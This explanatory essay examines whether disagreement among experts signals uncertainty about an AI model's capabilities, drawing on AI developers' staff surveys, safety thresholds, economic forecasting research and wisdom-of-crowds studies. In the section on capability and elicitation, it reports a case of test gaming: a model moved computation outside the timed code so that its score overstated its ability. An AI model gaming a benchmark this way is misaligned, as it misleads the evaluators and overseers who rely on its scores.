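# Expert disagreement about what an AI system can do, and what it is evidence of

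## What it means for experts to disagree about a system's abilities

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked 18 of its staff about a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that one of them thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer at the company. How strong is that one answer as evidence of what the model can do?

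If only one of 18 experts surveyed says a model can do a job, that answer may mean nothing, because the person may have misread the question or had an unusually good week with the model. It could also be the most useful answer in the survey, if that person was the only one who had worked out how to get the model to do the job. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Since the first computers, experts have argued about what computers can do, including whether a program could beat the best players at chess and later at Go, whether one could work out the shape of a protein, and whether language models can reason. People usually handle such disputes by weighing the arguments on each side. A separate question is whether how widely and how strongly experts disagree provides information that the arguments do not. This question now matters in practice because AI companies and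 some laws tie safety measures to judgements about what a model can do, and the people making those judgements often disagree.

### Capability and elicitation

A system's capability is what it can do when people make a serious effort to get its best performance, which may be far more than it does on a casual try. This effort is called elicitation. It includes writing prompts, connecting tools, sometimes training the model further, and building a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model work through a long task in steps.

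The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to a model's result. One of Anthropic's tests has a model speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model before Mythos Preview, made the program 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic counts a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup as equal to forty. Two experts who had each seen a different one of these runs could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the model can do a week's work or slightly less than a day's.

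Nobody knows that 427 is the ceiling, either. A success proves that the ability is there, while a failure proves only that these people, with these tools, did not bring it out. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company called the work of getting the most scientific help out of a model "challenging and error-prone", even for researchers with long experience of language models. (The remark concerns biology and chemistry, but it would be surprising if those fields were special.)

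Better tests may not settle these arguments, because a test stops revealing a model's limits once models can pass it. Anthropic used to give every new model a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model which failed them could not speed up AI research by much. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of the tasks, as the models just before it had, and the company concluded that the results no longer gave any evidence that a model fell short. By September 2026 it had stopped running those tests on new models.

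Test tasks also differ from real work because a test needs a clear score, and research often has none. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release and found that it did best on tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of feedback. It fell below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement, and METR tentatively thought that much of AI research is more like those two. Experts can therefore disagree about the model based on the same results, depending on whether they give more weight to the scores or to the exceptions.

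A score can also overstate a system's ability. In a timed exercise, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the code being timed, so the timed part did almost nothing. Anthropic checked the top-scoring runs by hand for tricks like this, but readers who see only the published score have to trust that the checks worked.

### Thresholds and commitments

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards. A safety commitment is a promise or legal duty to take a specific action, such as adding safeguards or withholding release, once a model reaches the threshold. METR's survey of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found twelve companies with a published policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which they would halt development. OpenAI, for example,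 requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" level, and while it is still developing one that reaches its "Critical" level. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

As worded in September 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, which the company treats as roughly doubling the pace. The staff member who thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level colleague was describing something well short of replacing all the research staff.

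An AI system's abilities vary by degree, but a threshold turns them into a yes or a no. Two experts with nearly equal estimates can disagree about whether a system crosses the threshold, with very different consequences for the developer, while two whose estimates are far apart can agree that it is safely below. How much a disagreement matters for a safety commitment therefore depends on where the threshold is, and can't be judged from the gap between the estimates alone.

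### Spread, individual uncertainty and intensity

"The experts are divided" can mean that their answers are far apart (spread), that each expert is unsure of his or her own answer (individual uncertainty), or that the sides hold and press their views strongly and persistently (intensity).

Suppose two panels of ten experts each estimate the probability that a model can do a dangerous task. On the first panel, all ten say 50%. On the second, five say 5% and five say 95%.

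| | All ten say 50% | Five say 5%, five say 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 45 points |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 90 points |
| Vote: more likely than not? | ten people on the fence | 5 to 5 |

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically fall from the average. It is the square root of the average squared distance. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers.

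Reading only the average is a mistake because it hides the difference between the two panels. On the unanimous panel, nobody has anything to tell the others, so the sensible next step is to run another test. On the split panel, five people will be badly wrong whatever the truth is. One half may have seen something the other has not, or the two halves may have understood the question differently. Either way, the easiest next step is to ask them for their reasons.

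A little algebra shows where the difference lies. Write *p* for each expert's probability and *m* for the panel's average. Then

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The left side is the uncertainty of a person who adopts the panel's average. The first term on the right is the experts' individual uncertainty, and the second is their spread (the standard deviation squared). For the unanimous panel the sum is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for the split panel it is 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025. The totals are the same, but most of the split panel's uncertainty comes from disagreement among the experts, while none of the unanimous panel's does.

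Each measure of spread also misses something. If nine experts on a panel say 5% and one says 95%, the standard deviation is 27 points. It is also 27 points if five say 23% and five say 77%, so a reader can't tell from the standard deviation whether a panel has a lone dissenter or is evenly split. The interquartile range of the nine-to-one panel is zero because everyone in the middle half said 5%. It doesn't reflect the dissenter at all, and it wouldn't reflect the one member of Anthropic's staff among 18 either.

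A vote records who dissents but not how confident anyone is. If the ten undecided experts had to vote yes or no and each tossed a coin, the result would fall between 6–4 and 4–6 about two times in three, and an outsider would think they held firm opposing views. Questionnaires can lose the same information. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, the lowest answer available for the key question was a chance under 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that this answer covers everything from 0% to 50%. The results would be identical whether everyone put the chance at 1% or at 49%, a difference that matters a great deal when the capability is dangerous.

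None of these figures measures how heated a disagreement is. There was a lot of doubt but little heated argument over METR's 11-week study, published in November 2026, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarised the estimate as roughly twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. That range is individual uncertainty, meaning one team's doubt about its own answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added that much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to read it.

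In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed its early warning threshold. Days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about a newer model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had placed below its threshold for automated research. He put METR's estimate at about 1.9 times, just under a doubling, and headed the passage "We Are Being Gaslit Here". METR and Mowshowitz leaned the same way on closely related questions but differed in intensity, so anyone judging the spread of opinion by the tone of the debate would have got it wrong.

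### Where the disagreement comes from

Experts can end up apart for at least five reasons, and a single dispute may mix several of them.

- They have different evidence. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on how ChatGPT's free voice mode fumbles simple questions while OpenAI's paid coding model can work alone for an hour; people who have met only one of the two will disagree about what "the AI" can do.
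- They have different causal models, meaning different beliefs about what leads to what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology but not on whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.
- They use different definitions. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold after readers pointed out that the language about doubling the rate of progress needed clarifying.
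- They have different stakes in the answer. METR warned that employees might feel pressed towards low-risk answers when their employer follows up on a worrying one, though it had no sign of strong pressure in the case it reviewed.
- Some of the difference is plain noise: a person asked twice may answer twice. When Anthropic went back to five staff members who had given its earlier model higher marks, some of them rated it lower on reflection.

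The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to extract chains of reasoning from hundreds of podcast interviews and then looked for where opposing chains diverge. In the debate over whether AI threatens human survival, about two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and comparatively few concerned present facts. The study covers what podcast guests said about risk, much of which lies in the future. A dispute over what an existing model can do now may well involve more disagreement about evidence and definitions.

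The reasons for disagreement matter because they have different remedies. Experts with different evidence can share their results, and experts with different definitions can agree on one. Asking more people, or asking the same people again, reduces noise. Disagreement caused by stakes is harder to resolve, because people with a stake in the answer rarely think it affects their view.

### Four readings of a split

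Economists who work with surveys of forecasters often treat the spread of answers as a measure of uncertainty, and by that standard a question with one dissenter among 18 experts looks fairly settled. Statisticians and the organisers of forecasting tournaments value spread because mistakes in opposite directions cancel when the answers are averaged, and they count the lone answer as one eighteenth of the estimate. Philosophers who write about disagreement between equally competent people take it as evidence about the experts' reliability, which gives each of the 18 some reason to trust his or her own judgement less. Sociologists of science and psychologists of judgement are more inclined to think the disagreement reveals something about the experts than about the system, and would first want to know what the dissenter works on and what he or she took "replace" to mean.

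Much of the disagreement over these readings depends on facts that can be checked. One is whether the experts share the same error. If they all rely on the same misleading test, their answers will cluster tightly around a wrong number. The narrow spread will look reassuring, and averaging will not remove their shared mistake. Another is whether they disagree about the facts or about the meaning of the words. If half a panel means "could do the job with help" and the other half means "could do it alone", the average mixes answers to two questions, and the spread reflects the loose wording more than the experts' ignorance of the system.

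If experts' estimates tend to be less accurate when they are more spread out, disagreement is a useful warning even when nobody can explain it. If not, a developer that becomes more or less cautious depending on whether its experts agree is responding to the wrong signal. Researchers can test this directly by comparing spread with error in old forecasts whose outcomes are known.

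## The case that spread measures uncertainty

Economists have compared the spread of forecasts with more direct measures of uncertainty since the early 1980s. They did so because investors and central banks want to know how uncertain the outlook for prices and output is, but most surveys ask each forecaster only for a single number, not how sure they are of it. Economists can calculate the spread from the numbers already collected.

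When the evidence on a question is decisive, competent people who have seen it tend to give the same answer. If their answers are far apart, the evidence probably leaves room for all of them, and an outsider can tell this without following the arguments. This holds however confident the experts sound. Giordani and Söderlind (2000), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, compared the reader of several forecasts to a patient with conflicting diagnoses from two doctors. Such a patient has reason to be unsure even if both doctors are sure.

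### Point forecasts and density forecasts

A point forecast is a single number, such as 3% inflation next year. A density forecast gives a probability for each range in which the outcome might fall. A quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected both since 1968.

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1983) describes a forecaster who sees a 10% chance that national output, measured in current dollars, will grow by 8 to 9%, a 40% chance of 9 to 10%, a 35% chance of 10 to 11%, and a 15% chance of 11 to 12%. The average is about 10%, which is roughly what the same person would give as a point forecast. The standard deviation, about 0.9 percentage points, measures the forecaster's individual uncertainty, which a point forecast leaves out.

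Economists can use density forecasts from many people to calculate spread and individual uncertainty separately, then check whether spread is a good proxy for uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros did this for 80 regular participants in the US survey between 1968 and 1981, matching 3,378 density forecasts with point forecasts by the same people. The spread usually understated the average forecaster's own uncertainty, especially when the end of the target year was near.

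The spread of forecasts can rise and fall with uncertainty even if it understates it. In the final 1987 version of their paper, Zarnowitz and Lambros reported some support for the view that forecasters disagree more when they are less certain. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, describe the association as modest.

Giordani and Söderlind made the stronger claim that spread was a good proxy for uncertainty about inflation. Using the same survey for 1969 to 1999, they calculated the spread of the forecasts, the average forecaster's own uncertainty, and the width of the distribution formed by pooling everyone's probabilities. They based their conclusion on the high correlation between spread and the width of the pooled distribution. The final article, Giordani and Söderlind (2003), has the same title and uses data to 2001. According to Rich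 and Tracy, it reported a link between spread and uncertainty that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

The correlation with the pooled distribution is weaker evidence than it looks. As with the two panels of ten experts, the pooled variance is made up of individual uncertainty and spread, so it would tend to move with spread even if spread were unrelated to how unsure the forecasters felt. Giordani and Söderlind had reason to care about the pooled figure because the beliefs of everyone who trades affect asset prices. They thought it hard to justify for forecasting unless individual forecasters underestimate their own uncertainty, which the forecasters in their sample did.

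Their estimates of individual uncertainty also had a technical flaw. They fitted a bell curve to each forecaster's probabilities. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014), in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters’ Uncertainty*, pointed out that when a forecaster uses only two ranges, the best-fitting bell curve has zero width. The resulting estimate then depends on when the software stops searching.

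### Shared and private error

These comparisons leave open why spread should track uncertainty in the first place. Lahiri and Sheng, in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), answered this by splitting each forecaster's mistake in two. Write the error of expert *i*, meaning the forecast minus the outcome, as

*eᵢ* = *s* + *uᵢ*

Here *s* is the shared error, which is the same for every expert. It might come from an oil shock nobody foresaw, a faulty statistic everyone used, or a model they all learned from the same textbook. The private error *uᵢ* might come from a slip, a hunch or a source the other experts lack. Suppose that both errors average out to zero over many questions, and that the private errors are unrelated to the shared error and to each other. The result then follows in four steps.

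1. Since the two parts are unrelated, their variances add up. The variance of a typical expert's error is var(*s*) + var(*u*).
2. All the experts are forecasting the same outcome, so the gap between two forecasts equals the gap between the two errors, *eᵢ* − *eⱼ* = *uᵢ* − *uⱼ*. The shared error cancels.
3. The spread therefore comes from private errors alone. On average, the variance of the forecasts around their own mean is var(*u*), if one divides by the number of experts minus one.
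4. Substituting this into the first step gives

total uncertainty = spread² + var(*s*)

where total uncertainty means the variance of a typical expert's error.

Spread is therefore a lower bound on experts' typical error. If their answers typically lie five years from their average, a typical expert is likely to be wrong by at least that much, because they can't all be right. But experts whose answers are close together could still share an error of any size.

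Spread is a good proxy for uncertainty when the shared error is small. Lahiri and Sheng expected it to be small in stable times, when few shocks hit everyone at once, and at short horizons, when little can happen between the forecast and the outcome. Spread can also be useful when the shared error is large but steady, because it then understates uncertainty by a constant amount (in variance) and still rises when uncertainty does. It fails when the shared error grows and nobody's forecast reflects it, as in the months before an unforeseen crisis.

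The gap can be large. Suppose twenty experts each estimate the year in which an AI system will first be able to do a certain job. Each expert's error has a standard deviation of 4 years, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.8, so 80% of the variance is shared. The total variance is 16, of which 12.8 is shared and 3.2 is specific to each expert. The expected spread is the square root of 3.2, or about 1.8 years.

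Averaging the twenty answers divides the private variance by twenty but doesn't reduce the shared variance. The variance of the average's error is 12.8 + 0.16 = 12.96, so the average is typically wrong by 3.6 years, twice the spread.

Someone who took the spread as a margin of error would expect the true year to fall within 1.8 years of the average about two-thirds of the time. It will do so only 38% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. Wrongly assuming that the experts' errors are independent would lead to a worse estimate, because the textbook formula for the error of an average divides the spread by the square root of twenty and gives 0.4 years, a ninth of the true 3.60. Asking a thousand experts with the same correlation would reduce the error of the average only to 3.58 years.

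For any correlation *r*, the expected spread is 4√(1 − *r*) and the typical error of the average is 4√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/20).

| Correlation between experts' errors | Expected spread (years) | Typical error of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 |

As the correlation nears 1, the spread shrinks toward zero but the error remains. Each expert is equally unreliable in every row of the table, but further down, the panel looks more certain while its average gets worse. The same relation holds in Giordani and Söderlind's forecasting model, where the variance of the combined forecast's error equals the individual variance minus the variance between forecasters. So for experts of a given quality, more spread means a better average, and the case for averaging starts from this relation.

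You can't tell from the spread on a single question which row of the table applies. A spread of 1.8 years could come from experts who are each typically wrong by 4 years and share most of their error, or from experts who are each typically wrong by 1.8 years but whose errors are independent, so that their average is off by only 0.4 years. Telling these panels apart requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Economists have decades of such records for inflation, but someone asking whether a new AI model can do a particular job usually has none.

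### Evidence from European surveys

The Bank of England began asking outside forecasters for probabilities in 1996, and the European Central Bank followed in 1999. Their surveys gave economists new data to test whether the spread of forecasts measures uncertainty.

Boero and colleagues had found no useful link between spread and individual uncertainty in the British data for 1996 to 2005, when inflation and growth were unusually steady. They then studied 27 quarterly surveys from 2006 to 2012, a period that included the financial crisis, with a little over twenty forecasters answering each time. Now the two moved together:

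| Correlation of spread with average individual uncertainty | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Output growth | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Squaring these correlations shows that spread accounts for 29% to 66% of the variation in uncertainty. The evidence is mixed on whether spread measures uncertainty best at short horizons. As the horizon lengthens, the correlation falls for inflation but rises for growth.

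The American research followed a similar pattern. Zarnowitz and Lambros found their positive link between spread and uncertainty in data dominated by the high inflation of the 1970s. Later researchers, who added the quieter decades that followed, did not find one. Boero and colleagues concluded that spread is a useful proxy for uncertainty when it varies widely, but that its small movements mean little.

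This seems to contradict Lahiri and Sheng, who expected spread to work best in calm periods. The conflict may partly arise because how close spread is to uncertainty and how well the two correlate are different questions. In calm years spread may be close to the true uncertainty, but if neither changes much, rounding and other noise in the answers can hide any link between them. A crisis raises both sharply, which produces a high correlation even if spread is then a poor measure of the amount of uncertainty. In the British data, spread rose proportionately more than individual uncertainty did. Rich and Tracy noted that the high correlations came mainly from the few surveys around the start of the crisis, so the evidence is closer to one event than to 27 independent observations.

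The European Central Bank's survey is larger, and there the link between disagreement and uncertainty was very weak even with the crisis included. In *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, Rich, Song and Tracy (2012) examined the survey's forecasts of inflation and growth from 1999 to 2011. They had 44 to 51 complete responses in an average quarter, depending on the question. They measured uncertainty by both the variance of the pooled distribution and the interquartile range of each forecaster's probabilities, and concluded that disagreement was not a valid proxy for it.

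Averaging over the whole panel might have hidden a link between disagreement and uncertainty in individual forecasters. Rich and Tracy tested this with data to 2017. For each forecaster, they calculated the average distance between that person's forecast and everyone else's, and compared it with how unsure the person was. The relationship was too small to matter, both before and after the financial crisis. This counts against Lahiri and Sheng's expectation that the link would be stronger in calm times.

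Rich and Tracy's data also suggest a reason. How unsure a forecaster claims to be is largely a personal trait that persists between surveys, while disagreement across the whole group rises and falls with events. Boero and colleagues saw the same trait in Britain. When they ranked 17 regular forecasters from least to most certain on each of six questions, the rankings were very similar (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

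### The defenders' reply

If stated uncertainty is partly a matter of temperament, it may be the wrong standard for judging spread. The critics have shown that spread doesn't match how unsure forecasters say they are. A defender can answer that spread should be judged against how hard the outcome is to predict, and that forecasters' stated uncertainty is a poor guide to that.

There is good evidence for the last part. Rich, Song and Tracy found no correspondence between changes in forecasters' stated uncertainty and changes in their accuracy. Almost two thirds of the probabilities in the Bank of England's survey were multiples of 5%, which means many respondents were giving rough impressions. The design of a questionnaire can also distort the answers. In early 2009, the lowest range for economic growth in the European Central Bank's survey was "-1% or less". Many forecasters put most of their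 probability there, which made them look very certain during a historic slump. Rich and Tracy excluded that quarter's growth forecasts.

Li and Tay (2021), in *The Role of Macroeconomic and Policy Uncertainty in Density Forecast Dispersion*, support the defenders more directly. They compared 6,734 density forecasts from the US survey between 1992 and 2016 with an index of how predictable the American economy was at the time. The spread between forecasters was related to the index, especially for longer-term forecasts. The uncertainty forecasters stated was not related to the spread and showed little sign of following the index. The survey form itself appeared to affect stated uncertainty, since forecasters' stated ranges narrowed when the survey lowered its top range for inflation from above 8% to above 4% in 2014.

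On this evidence, an outsider may learn more from how far apart forecasters are than from how sure each one claims to be. This supports using spread as a measure of uncertainty and considerably weakens the European results. But spread still leaves out the errors that forecasters share. It can widen in unpredictable times and still be far too narrow, and its correlation with an index doesn't show by how much. Economists can check the gap against past outcomes. A one-off question about a new technology has no such record, so although a wide spread is good grounds for doubt, a narrow one needs other evidence before it justifies confidence.

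### Grading agreement and evidence separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, asks its authors to assess the evidence for each key finding as well as the agreement on it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells them to grade agreement as low, medium or high, and evidence as limited, medium or robust. The evidence grade depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, which is usually strongest when several independent lines support the same conclusion.

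The two grades form a grid of nine boxes. Confidence, which has five levels from very low to very high, increases towards the corner where agreement is high and evidence is robust. Authors must also explain in the chapter how they arrived at their grades. If agreement is low and evidence is limited, they report the two grades without a level of confidence.

Earlier guidance had a similar pair of scales, but only one of the IPCC's three working groups used them, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). An outside review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, recommended in 2010 that all three use them. The new guidance based every key finding on an evaluation of evidence and agreement.

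Grading evidence and agreement separately protects against mistaking a shared error for knowledge. Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 would give answers within a year or so of one another and earn a high grade for agreement, but if they all relied on the same model or test, the evidence would be graded as limited. "Robust evidence, low agreement" means that experts have plenty of data but disagree about how to interpret it, so collecting more of the same may not help.

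Of the 18 Anthropic staff members, 17 did not think that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, so the method would give a high grade for agreement. The grade for evidence would depend on factors such as how much each had used the model for research and whether they had learned its limits from separate work or from the same few tests.

The IPCC's grid only partly protects against shared error. More agreement goes with more confidence even where the evidence is limited, so a group that shares an error is still assigned somewhat more confidence because it is unanimous. The people who judge whether the lines of evidence are independent may also share a blind spot.

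Group discussion can make this worse. In their guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warned that a group tends to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. In terms of the table above, the group's shared error replaces some of each person's private error. If a meeting raised the correlation between twenty experts' errors from 0.5 to 0.95 without making any of them more accurate, their spread would fall from 2.8 years to 0.9, while the typical error of their average would rise from 2.9 years to 3.9. As one possible remedy, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that each author write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion begins.

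## The case that a divided crowd gives a better average

Experts who write down their views before a meeting keep their errors independent, so more of those errors cancel in the average. The average can then be close to the truth even when almost none of the individual answers are. People who study this effect, known as the wisdom of crowds, see a wide spread of answers as the reason averaging works rather than as a warning.

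People who make this case usually cite a competition at a livestock show in the west of England. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once a butcher had slaughtered and dressed it. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the dressed ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.8%.

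Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found mistakes in both numbers. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, the middle guess was 1,208, and the mean guess was 1,197, exactly right to the nearest pound. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If 787 people make independent errors of that size, with no shared error, their mean will typically be about 2 pounds off, so Galton's crowd seems to have had almost no shared error. It helped that the competitors included butchers and farmers, some of them expert judges of cattle.

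### The identity behind averaging

The arithmetic behind the ox applies to any set of estimates. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), derived it for neural networks, programs that learn from examples, because they wanted to know when several networks together do better than one. Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, later popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem:

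squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

To prove it, write *xᵢ* for each estimate, *m* for their average and *t* for the truth.

1. Split each person's error into two parts: *xᵢ* − *t* = (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*).
2. Square both sides: (*xᵢ* − *t*)² = (*xᵢ* − *m*)² + 2(*xᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².
3. Average over everyone. The middle term disappears, because the distances above and below an average add up to zero.
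4. What remains is: average individual squared error = variance + (*m* − *t*)². Moving the variance to the other side gives the identity.

Suppose three people estimate 2, 6 and 10, and the truth is 7. Their average is 6, so its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 25, 1 and 9, which average 11.67. The estimates' squared distances from their own average are 16, 0 and 16, so their variance is 10.67 (dividing by three, not two). Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives 11.67 − 10.67 = 1, which is the squared error of the group's average.

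Since a variance can't be negative, the average is never worse than its contributors' typical squared error, however biased they are. It is tempting to go further and conclude that more spread means a smaller error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) attributes that conclusion to Page and calls it a significant mathematical mistake. A few more panels, all facing the same truth of 7, show what goes wrong:

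| Estimates | Average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 6, 10 | 6 | 11.67 | 10.67 | 1 |
| 0, 6, 12 | 6 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 2, 6, 19 | 9 | 56.67 | 52.67 | 4 |

The third row has much more spread than the first, but its average is exactly as wrong because the individual errors grew by the same amount. In the last row they grew by more than the spread did, so the average is worse. Extra spread improves the average only if the individual errors grow by less, and on harder questions both usually grow. You also can't use the identity to work out the average's error in advance, because calculating the individual errors requires knowing the truth.

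Krogh and Vedelsby stated that condition themselves, and it affected their own experiments. They tried to make five networks disagree by withholding a different set of examples from each. This gave each network less to learn from, but they hoped the added disagreement would more than make up for it. In the runs they reported, withholding 40 of 200 examples produced the same combined error as withholding none. In other set-ups, withholding examples could raise or lower the combined error.

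They had more success using disagreement to find where the networks were weak. They picked each new training example from 800 candidates, choosing the one on which the networks disagreed most, and the group learned considerably faster than it did with random examples. This method treats disagreement as a sign of where the error is, much as the economists do.

### Testing whether spread predicts the error of the average

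Whether a wider spread in a panel's answers goes with a more or less accurate average depends on what one compares. A researcher can check whether a single panel does worse on the questions that divide it, or whether more divided panels do better than less divided ones on the same question.

On the first comparison, wide spread is a bad sign. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) used the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters from 1968 to 2019 and found that the average forecast of national output tended to be further off when the forecasters were further apart. The rank correlation between spread and error, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters later and 0.14 for four quarters later. When they replaced the real forecasters with simulated ones who had the same spread but no shared error, the correlations rose to between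 0.37 and 0.44, a difference that shared error would explain.

The real crowd's average also beat most of its members much less often than the simulated crowd's did. Across 8,650 sets of forecasts covering ten economic indicators, it did so 66.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% in the simulation. In one case, 85% of the forecasters beat the average because four extreme forecasts had skewed it.

*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) suggests that divided panels of AI forecasters do worse because the assets they disagree about are harder to predict. It studied an investment research company's own system, in which Google's Gemini models forecast an asset's price about three months ahead under seven different sets of instructions. Over 928 outcomes, the average of the seven forecasts missed by 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they disagreed least and by 21.05 points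 in the quarter where they disagreed most. Guessing that the price would not change missed by similar amounts in the same two groups, 9.89 and 21.15 points. The forecasts differed more for assets whose prices had been volatile, and once Ramdowar allowed for that volatility, disagreement had no detectable link to error. The study covers only four overlapping periods, so the result may not hold in other markets.

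Knowing that a question is hard also doesn't tell you whether the average is too high or too low. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) examined growth projections by US Federal Reserve officials from 1994 to 2025. The spread of the projections rose with public measures of uncertainty, but the average was no more likely to be too high, or too low, when the spread was wide. The direction of the error did vary with an index built from the minutes of the officials' meetings. When the index was low, the average projection turned out about 0.7 points too high, and when the index was high, about 0.5 points too low.

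The second comparison, which holds the question fixed, is more favorable to spread. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students in São Paulo to guess the number of candies in a jar, then drew thousands of random subgroups from the answers. Differences in spread between subgroups came from chance rather than the difficulty of the question, and the more divided subgroups were about as accurate as the others, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.07.

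Disagreement may help more when it comes from different ways of thinking. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) compared committees of language models on sets of forecasting questions. On one set, committees whose members disagreed more tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.21, and it was positive in all seven subsets of the data. On another set, the correlation was 0.02. The paper attributes the difference to how the committees combined their answers: on the first set they had to choose among competing answers, so a dissenter could change the result, while on the second they took the median of the members' probabilities, which largely ignores dissenters. This is decent support for the wisdom-of-crowds reading, but the effect is modest.

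The São Paulo students also shared large errors on some questions. Nobre and Fontanari had 139 of them guess the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. Their average was 1.8% too low for the strip and 28.4% too low for the book. The candy guesses averaged 531 when the jar held 636. On that question, the average of five randomly chosen students was more likely to come within 5% of the truth than the average of the whole class, which missed by more than that.

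### When agreement signals accuracy

If spread is valuable, letting experts see each other's answers should be harmful. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. Each student gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had recorded in 2006. Between rounds, some groups saw none of their members' answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw every member's estimates. The researchers paid students for accuracy, not for conforming.

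Seeing other answers sharply narrowed the spread, but the error of the average fell only slightly, and not significantly. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider relying on the range would have been worse informed than before. The students also became more confident.

Lorenz and colleagues treated that confidence as misleading, but the identity suggests it was partly deserved. If the variance falls a lot and the error of the average stays about the same, the typical individual's error must fall. The students had moved closer to the truth by borrowing from one another. It would still be a mistake to treat their twelve new answers as independent confirmations.

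Other researchers dispute how general the result is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) pointed to an earlier experiment in which feedback, given as statistics or arguments, made estimates more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether discussion helps or hurts depends on the combination of how the first estimates are distributed and how much a few people dominate the network.

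Agreement is better evidence when people reach it separately, over many cases. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, showed that the experts who agree most with their colleagues tend to be the most accurate. Good judges agree because they reach the same correct answers, while weak judges make mistakes on different cases. If a doctor is right on 80% of yes/no diagnoses, a colleague who is right on 90% will agree with that doctor in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, including those where both are wrong. A colleague who is right on only 60% will agree in 56%.

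This held up in real data, where the rank correlation between agreement with others and accuracy was 0.56 among 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 among 40 dermatologists looking at skin lesions, and 0.84 among 90 forecasters of political events. Groups of three similar judges also made better majority decisions than groups of dissimilar ones, which counts against choosing a panel for its disagreements. Twenty or thirty cases per person were enough to identify the stronger judges.

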